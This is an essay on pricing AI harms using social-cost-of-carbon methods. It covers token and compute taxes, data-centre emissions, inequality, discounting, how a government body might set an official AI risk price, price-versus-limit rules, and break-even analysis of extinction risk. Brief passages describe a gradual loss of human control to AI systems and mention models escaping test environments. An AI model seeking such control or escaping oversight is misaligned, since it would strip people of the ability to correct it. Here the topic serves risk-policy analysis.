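Faivre and Cen point to lost payroll taxes, a cost that is easier to count. A firm that replaces a worker with software stops paying these taxes, which fund programmes that displaced workers may need. US employers and workers together pay 15.3 percent on most wages, so automating a $50,000 job removes $7,650 a year from public funds unless the worker finds another job.

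### Taxing tokens and compute

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. They argue that automation threatens tax revenue and living standards and could leave citizens with less power. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also support token taxes, but only on final consumers. They would exempt businesses because taxing the tools of production makes an economy less efficient. For the same reason, they would mostly save taxes on compute for a later stage, when AI systems control much of the economy.

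Korinek and Lockwood designed these taxes to raise revenue and say they don't analyze how to correct externalities. The difference matters a great deal for displaced workers, because the exemption covers the tokens that replace them. A corrective charge would instead tax a call centre's automated agents and exempt a household asking for a recipe. Korinek and Lockwood do see a case for taxing labour-replacing technology to steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but they think this would stop working once labour had lost most of its value.

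### Data-centre emissions and electricity bills

The carbon method applies unchanged to data-centre emissions. *AI Cap-and-Trade* puts US emissions at 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At EPA's $190 a tonne, each kilowatt-hour causes about 7 cents of climate damage, or 0.3 cents at the 2019 domestic value of $8 a tonne. One proposal would tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $142 a tonne.

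The total climate damage depends on which electricity use is counted. If each prompt uses about a third of a watt-hour, OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts would cause roughly $22 million of climate damage a year, not counting training or long agent tasks. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use nearly 1,000 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030. If that electricity were as carbon-intensive as today's US average, it would cause about $85 billion of damage that year at EPA's social cost of carbon for 2030.

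These figures use average emissions, but a charge should reflect emissions from the power plants that run because of the extra demand. Analysts also can't cleanly separate AI from other computing. Charging power plants for their carbon would avoid both problems without penalizing a data centre that runs on wind power. This harm doesn't need a separate AI tax, and Faivre and Cen warn against charging for the same emissions twice.

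Higher electricity bills need a different charge. According to Faivre and Cen, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of data centres. Part of such an increase is a transfer from households to electricity producers, which a plain benefit-cost test does not count. The rest may pay for power lines and plants that the utility built for data centres. If the data centres use less power than they promised, the utility may recover the cost from its other customers.

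Reserved capacity is the best unit for that cost, rather than electricity used. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years. A centre that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 600 pays for 850. This minimum payment works much like a corrective charge, and regulators can set it from construction costs without estimating damage centuries ahead. They still need to know how much of each household's bill increase comes from data centres and how much from fuel prices or old equipment.

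### Concentrated wealth and power

Lasting inequality could do great harm without lowering total income. Suppose the richest 1 percent's share of consumption rises from 10 to 30 percent while total consumption stays the same. The gains and losses sum to zero. But if the elasticity of marginal utility is 1, the shift reduces welfare as much as a 21 percent cut in everyone's consumption.

The unit here could be a percentage point of national consumption that moves to the richest people. Evidence that AI has caused such a shift is much weaker than the evidence on hiring. Korinek and Lockwood warn that income concentration could become extreme, but they describe a future in which machines do nearly all the work. *AI Cap-and-Trade* calls the market for leading AI models an oligopoly, because a new competitor would need tens of billions of dollars for chips. The wealth could still be widely shared,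 since pension funds may own the shares and customers may gain from low prices. An analyst would need data on who owns AI companies, how much of their owners' gains come from AI, and whether those gains last for generations.

The power that comes with wealth is even harder to price. Equity weights can reflect that a dollar matters less to a billionaire, but they don't measure the harm to everyone else if the billionaire can block a tax or choose a government. Korinek and Lockwood discuss public ownership of shares in AI companies, which wouldn't require pricing these harms. The shares would pay little if AI fell short of expectations and a lot if it transformed the economy.

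### Harms that should not have a price

Faivre and Cen think some harms, especially privacy loss and discrimination, are poor candidates for taxation. Both are hard to measure, but Faivre and Cen mainly object that a price implies some amount of violation is acceptable if it is paid for. A lender that earns $1 million from a model that discriminates and pays a $600,000 tax on the harm will keep using the model.

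The carbon method prices deaths using the value of a statistical life, which applies to small risks spread over many unknown people. This approach doesn't suit discrimination, because a rejected borrower is an identifiable person with a legal right to fair treatment. A ban with compensation for victims suits this harm better than a tax.

### When incomes grow unequally

If AI makes average consumption grow very fast, the Ramsey formula gives gradual harm in later decades very little weight. That is reasonable only for people who share in the growth.

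Suppose AI raises average growth to 10 percent a year while a translator's income does not change. The table shows the present value of a $1,000 loss in 30 years, using EPA's central values for time preference (0.2 percent) and elasticity (1.24).

| Person | Growth in consumption | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 10% | 12.6% | $28 |
| Person with ordinary growth | 2% | 2.68% | $452 |
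| Translator | 0% | 0.2% | $942 |
| Person whose income shrinks | −1% | −1.04% | $1,368 |

Discounted at her own growth rate, the translator's loss counts 33 times as much as it would at the average rate. If one person in ten is in her position and everyone loses $1,000, the average loss is worth $120 today, compared with $28 if every loss is discounted at the average rate. Nearly four-fifths of the $120 comes from the people in her position.

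In the central case that Growiec and Prettner use, growth is 30 percent and the average discount rate is 48 percent. The same $1,000 is worth less than a cent at that rate, but it is worth $412 to someone whose income doesn't grow.

An analyst could instead discount at the average rate and then apply an equity weight based on incomes in 30 years. By then the average person would be about 17 times as rich as the translator, so the weight would be about 35 and the answer would be nearly the same. Combining that weight with the translator's own discount rate would count her poverty twice.

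Growth also makes compensation cheap. After 30 years in this example, a 1 percent tax on the 90 percent of people who share in the growth would more than double the incomes of those left out. Much of the harm would then come from the winners' refusal to pay, which is one reason concentrated power matters even when average incomes are rising.

### A slow loss of human influence

Some AI harms would leave people alive but unable to repair the damage. People might gradually hand AI systems control of companies, armies and public budgets until they could no longer take that control back. Nobody would have to die, and incomes might rise for most of the transition.

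Korinek and Lockwood consider an economic version of gradual harm, in which AI systems produce most goods and services and use a growing share of them for purposes other than human consumption. They treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the capital were worth $100 trillion, the tax would raise $4 trillion a year, provided the government could still collect it.

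Population ethics matters less for gradual harms than for extinction, because later generations exist and bear the loss. Suppose people would give up 10 percent of their consumption each year to keep their influence. With the discounting used in the opening comparison, losing that influence permanently would be equivalent to losing ten years of consumption. For the United States, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of about $190 billion.

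A decision can also be costly because it makes an existing harm harder to undo. Suppose the 1 percent loss is under way and people expect to reverse it after ten years. A decision that adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the loss is permanent then costs the United States about $1.7 trillion, even if nothing visible changes immediately.

While people can still take back control, the tools for gradual harm apply, which are to measure the loss, compensate those who bear it and reverse the decisions that caused it. The risk of passing the point of no return should be treated like the risk of extinction, with a charge for small increases in probability and a limit on large ones. Faivre and Cen similarly recommend acting close to the source when harm is hard to reverse, instead of waiting to charge users. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a limit would have to come early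 and would sometimes block harmless uses of AI.

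## Could a government body set an official price for AI risk?

Someone with authority would have to choose the inputs to the price before a government could charge for AI risk. The Interagency Working Group (IWG) did this for carbon, and its procedures show how much of that work a committee can do when the science is unsettled.

### How the IWG worked

Before the IWG, each US agency picked its own value. In 2008 the Energy Department used a range of $0 to $20 a tonne and the Transportation Department proposed $7, both for damage inside the United States. EPA published preliminary figures of $40 and $68 for worldwide damage.

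OMB and the Council of Economic Advisers convened the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, which included four other White House offices and six departments and agencies: EPA, Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Transportation and Treasury. According to its *Technical Support Document* (2010), the group took its first interim values from published estimates and did no original analysis. Its central figure of $19 was the midpoint between $5 and $33.

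For the 2010 values, the group gave each of its three models equal weight. It used the same assumptions about climate sensitivity, discount rates, and future growth and emissions in all three, but otherwise left the models unchanged. It published four values for a tonne emitted in 2010. Three were averages at different discount rates ($5, $21 and $35). The fourth, $65, was the 95th percentile at the central rate of 3 percent. The group included it to show what a tonne would cost if warming proved much more harmful than expected.

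GAO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) explains that the IWG made its decisions by consensus and had no duty to record its meetings. The public commented on the values when agencies used them in proposed rules. Several commenters pointed out that the modellers had updated their models, and these comments helped persuade the group to revise the values in 2013.

The US government could quickly set up a similar group for AI, perhaps adding the Labor and Homeland Security departments. The group would have far fewer estimates to average, because the economic models of AI extinction don't estimate the risk.

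The group could average forecasts instead, but the result would depend largely on the averaging method. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical forecasters gave median estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent. The ordinary average of those two numbers is about 10 percent, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5 percent. The high-damage value for AI would be the opinion of the more worried experts, whereas the one for carbon came from thousands of model runs. The AI value would still be worth publishing, with a label explaining its source.

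### The National Academies' repairs

The IWG asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to improve its method. Their report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), recommended replacing the three bundled models with four separate modules, for population and economic growth, climate, damages, and discounting. Specialists could then update one module without rebuilding the others. The committee acknowledged that separate modules can miss feedbacks, such as climate damage that slows growth and so reduces later emissions.

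Each module had to be consistent with peer-reviewed research, include an account of its uncertainties (including those nobody had quantified), and be open enough for other researchers to check and modify. The committee also wanted the government to make clear which parts were based on evidence and which on judgement.

It proposed an update roughly every five years, in three steps. Experts inside and outside government would prepare the revision, the public would comment on a draft, and an independent scientific panel would then review the method and suggest improvements for the next update. Some changes could be made soon, such as adopting a simple climate model like FaIR and updating the damage functions. Others needed years of research, such as accounting for damage from sudden thresholds and for the effects of one region's losses on another.

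President Trump disbanded the IWG within months of the report, so EPA made most of the near-term fixes in its 2023 estimates. Seven outside experts reviewed its draft, and EPA published their comments with its replies. Maureen Cropper, who had modelled extinction in 1976 and later co-chaired the Academies' committee, judged that EPA had met all the short-term recommendations and some of the longer-term ones.

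Other reviewers were less satisfied. Catherine Kling complained that EPA's table of recommendations listed only those it had followed. Michael Oppenheimer found the number of missing damages "rather startling" and wanted at least rough allowances for them. EPA rewrote its explanations but refused to add rough multipliers and left the core method unchanged. Karen Fisher-Vanden noted that some of the people who had advised the Academies had also produced the new estimates, and that researchers outside this group felt excluded.

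That last problem would be worse for AI. Many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that would pay the charge. A review panel would need some of them to explain the systems, but they shouldn't make up the majority.

### An AI price, module by module

The table divides an AI price the same way. The owners listed are suggestions, since no government has assigned this work. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and AISI is its British counterpart.

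| Module | Possible owner | What could fill it now | What would stay empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI activity and growth | Commerce and Energy departments | Data on computing, electricity and use | Forecasts beyond a few years |
| Capability and control | CAISI or AISI | Model tests and incident reports | A stable amount of capability per unit of activity |
| Gradual damage | Labor Department and EPA | Emissions, electricity costs and some wage losses | Losses from concentrated power |
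| Extinction | No obvious owner | Expert forecasts and values for living people's lives | A tested link from capability to extinction |
| Discounting | OMB and the Treasury | The Ramsey formula and a rate near 2 percent | An agreed value for people who may never exist |

Discounting would need the least new work. The extinction component would fail the Academies' test of scientific basis, even with a clear description of its uncertainty. In the near term, a government body taking an honest approach would price data-centre emissions and some electricity costs, publish extinction forecasts separately, and leave the links between them for later research.

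Feedbacks between modules would also matter more than they do for carbon. AI systems already help to build their successors, so the capability module's results would affect the activity module, which supplies its inputs. Extinction would end the population projection that every other module depends on. The discounting module could keep the five-year update schedule, but model tests can become outdated within months and would need updating much more often.

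### Which decisions would use it?

Federal agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Agencies therefore had regular occasion to use the social cost of carbon when setting emissions limits and efficiency standards. The Interagency Working Group restricted its values to rules with small effects on world emissions, but most federal rules met that condition.

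AI has few equivalents. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported in September that the only measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterm elections dealt with AI's effect on electricity bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on the most advanced models that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones.

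Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Britain has no dedicated AI statute, so AISI can test a model but can't forbid its release.

A licensing regulator could use a price to decide how many months of testing to require, or whether an extra safeguard was worth its cost. Each of these decisions changes the risk slightly, as did most of the rules that used the SCC. A marginal price may not suit a decision as large as whether to release a model at all. An official price could also help measure the benefits of the White House's requirement that frontier developers hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

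### The argument that ended the carbon price

In May 2025 OMB ended the uniform estimate. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OMB's regulatory review office, told agencies that the cases requiring a dollar value for greenhouse gas emissions should be "few to none". Even where a court required agencies to count the tonnes emitted, he told them not to convert the tonnes into money, because the uncertainties were "too great". He argued that very uncertain dollar figures mislead the public and distort decisions when officials weigh them against more concrete costs.

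Clark listed eight uncertainties. Some concern climate change, including how far human emissions cause it and how it affects the economy. But others, such as economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate, apply to any project that lasts a century. If these uncertainties ruled out a dollar value, agencies couldn't assess a dam or a nuclear waste store either.

An official price for AI risk would be harder to defend against Clark's criticisms than a carbon price. Carbon emissions can be measured in tonnes, and estimates of their harm can draw on records of past warming and death statistics from 40 countries. An AI price would be subject to nearly every uncertainty on Clark's list, with no comparable evidence about extinction.

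One of EPA's reviewers, Wolfram Schlenker, had already given the standard reply. He wrote that using no value because the analysis is uncertain "does not avoid the problem but instead chooses ...". An American appeals court had reasoned similarly in 2008. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) made the broader point that any decision to go ahead or not implies some value for carbon.

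The British version is more accurate. If a regulator blocks a system that would have brought $2 billion of benefits, and does so only because it fears a catastrophe, it has valued avoiding that risk at $2 billion or more, even without publishing a price. The implied value is zero only if officials leave the risk out of the decision. EPA left climate damage out of its totals when it repealed the vehicle standards, so Schlenker's reply applies to that case.

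Uncertainty about AI risk doesn't justify pricing it at zero. Suppose a system has an even chance of being harmless and an even chance of adding a 1 in a million risk of extinction. The expected added risk is 1 in 2 million. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $1.7 billion. But Clark is right that a bad figure can do damage. If a regulator published a price of $1 million for that system, a developer could pay it and claim to have covered the harm. Publishing a range, with the weakest inputs clearly marked, would be better than publishing that price or none at all.

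The IWG was also easy to abolish. OMB's regulatory review office had helped to convene it in 2009, according to the House Natural Resources Committee (2015), and the same office issued Clark's instructions 16 years later. In his order, the president had criticized the SCC for lacking "a foundation in legislation". No act of Congress required the federal figure, so a president could remove what an earlier one had created. Washington State and Minnesota, which wrote carbon values into law, still use them.

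An AI price would be more secure if Congress required a regulator to publish and update it. Any of the three bills could include that duty, and Congress could repeal it only by passing another law. The bill should specify the procedure for setting the price but not the figure itself. Washington State's law refers to the 2016 table, which has tied the state to an outdated value.

### A price derived from a target

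Britain dropped the SCC in 2009 because of uncertainty too, but it kept a carbon price. In 2007, officials had valued a tonne of emissions at £25.50, using damage estimates from the Stern Review. They switched to the marginal abatement cost, the cost of the last and most expensive cut needed to meet a climate target. For sectors outside the European carbon market, this gave a price of £60 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

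With perfect information, the two methods would give the same figure. A government would cut emissions until the next cut cost as much as the damage it prevented, so the abatement cost at the best target would equal the SCC. In practice, governments set targets through political negotiation and without full information, so the two figures can differ widely.

Britain has used target-based values under both Labour and Conservative governments. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives the value for 2025 as £273 a tonne, plus or minus 50 percent. The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) calls the method more credible because it relies less on uncertain damage estimates. But abatement costs are uncertain too. For 2040, the government's own model gave £576 a tonne, while the median of the international models was £326, which officials used as their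 anchor.

Stern and Stiglitz (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures*, urged the United States to do the same. They argued that once a government adopts a target, the right price is the one that will meet it. They suggested about $100 a tonne for 2030, twice the IWG's value. The Roosevelt Institute (2022) proposed a milder change, in which the IWG would use target-based prices as a benchmark for its own figures.

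Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, call the underlying method a guardrail approach. Governments first ask what they must do to avoid the most extreme damage, then check whether they can do it at an acceptable cost. The method is attractive for AI because it suits dangers whose probabilities nobody can describe.

Suppose a planned release carries a 3 in a million risk of extinction and the government sets a limit of 1 in a million.

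| Measure | Risk removed | Cost | Cost per millionth of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 1 in a million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Six more months of testing | 1 in a million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Rebuilding the monitoring system | 0.5 in a million | $3 billion | $6 billion |

The first two measures meet the limit, so the target-based price is $500 million for each millionth of risk. That price implies that avoiding certain extinction is worth $500 trillion, or about $61,000 for each person alive. Few governments would defend such a low figure. If each life is valued at $10 million, a millionth of risk costs $82 billion and the new monitoring system is clearly worth buying.

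A target therefore still requires a judgement about what survival is worth, though the arithmetic can make that judgement visible. It also requires measuring risk, because someone has to know that the audit lowers the risk by 1 in a million. A government could instead target something measurable, such as how often a model escapes its test environment, and calculate the cost of meeting that target. The price would then be easy to check but might have little connection with extinction. For carbon, by contrast, climate science connects the temperature target to emissions.

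### Prices or limits?

If a government can set a target, it could also impose it directly as a limit. In 1974 Weitzman worked out when a limit is better than a price. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restates the rule. With a price, companies know what the next unit of pollution will cost them, but nobody knows how much they will emit. With a limit, the amount is certain but the cost isn't. When the regulator is unsure how much it will cost to cut pollution, the advantage of a price is:

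advantage = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here σ is the typical error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of the next cut, c is how fast that cost rises as companies cut more, and b is how fast the benefit of the next cut falls. A price is better than a limit if the result is positive, and worse if it is negative.

Suppose the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions rises by $2 for every million tonnes cut, and the regulator's estimate of that cost may be $4 a tonne too high or too low. A price is better than a limit by $4 million if the benefit of cutting each further tonne stays the same, but a limit is better by $8 million if that benefit falls by $6 for every million tonnes cut.

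A charge suits carbon because a few years' emissions are a small part of all the carbon dioxide in the air and each tonne does about the same damage. A limit may suit the most dangerous AI activity better. If danger rises sharply beyond some level of capability, and caution proves more expensive than the regulator expected, companies facing a charge will pay it and go past that level. A limit would stop them, but at a higher cost.

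Uncertainty about the overall size of the benefits doesn't affect this comparison if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. So a regulator could choose between a charge and a limit without knowing exactly how bad AI harm is, as long as it knew how steeply the harm rises. But *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) points out that the rule assumes regulators can assign probabilities to both costs and damages. They can't do this with any confidence for extinction.

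Even so, a limit is safer near a suspected threshold, because a mistake in setting a charge could be irreversible. Further from the threshold, a charge gives companies more freedom to find cheap precautions. Weitzman notes that a well-designed combination, such as a price with a ceiling on the quantity, does at least as well as either alone.

### How large would the risk have to be?

Break-even analysis avoids the need for an official probability. The analyst calculates how much risk a rule must remove to justify its cost:

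break-even cut in risk = cost of the rule ÷ value of the loss

American agencies can already use break-even analysis. OMB's 2003 Circular A-4, now back in force, recommends it when officials can't quantify an important benefit.

Suppose a rule requires outside audits and longer testing, at a total cost of $5 billion a year, including the benefits lost to delay. If 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the loss from extinction is $3.4 quadrillion, and the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 680,000. If everyone alive worldwide is counted at the same value, the rule needs to lower that risk by only 1 in 16 million.

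An official may have no idea whether a rule can lower the risk by 1 in 680,000. It is easier to ask what share of each group's forecast risk the rule must remove. The table counts only American lives and adds a second rule that costs 100 times as much. The rows for the worried and sceptical groups are approximate because those groups were asked about existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction.

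| Forecast | Risk per year | Share a $5 billion rule must remove | Share a $500 billion rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 1 in 390 | 0.06% | 6% |
| AI researchers | 1 in 2,000 | 0.3% | 29% |
| Superforecasters | 1 in 20,000 | 3% | more than all of it |
| Sceptical group | 1 in 64,000 | 9% | more than all of it |

The worried and sceptical groups could both support the cheaper rule if they believed it would remove a tenth of the risk, but they would still disagree about the expensive one. An official price would force the government to pick one forecast for both rules, even though it doesn't need to pick one to decide on the cheaper rule.

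The method also answers part of Clark's objection, because officials don't have to publish an uncertain estimate of the benefit. They still need a value for human life and some reason to believe that audits and testing remove a tenth of the risk. Evidence about the early steps towards an accident, such as how often auditors catch a flaw, would help them judge that reduction.

Extinction is so large a loss that an agency could use break-even analysis to defend almost any cheap rule by claiming that it removes a tiny share of the risk. One safeguard is to keep a public total of these claims. If agencies claim that each of 50 rules removes 3 percent of the original risk, the total is 150 percent, so some of the claims must be wrong.
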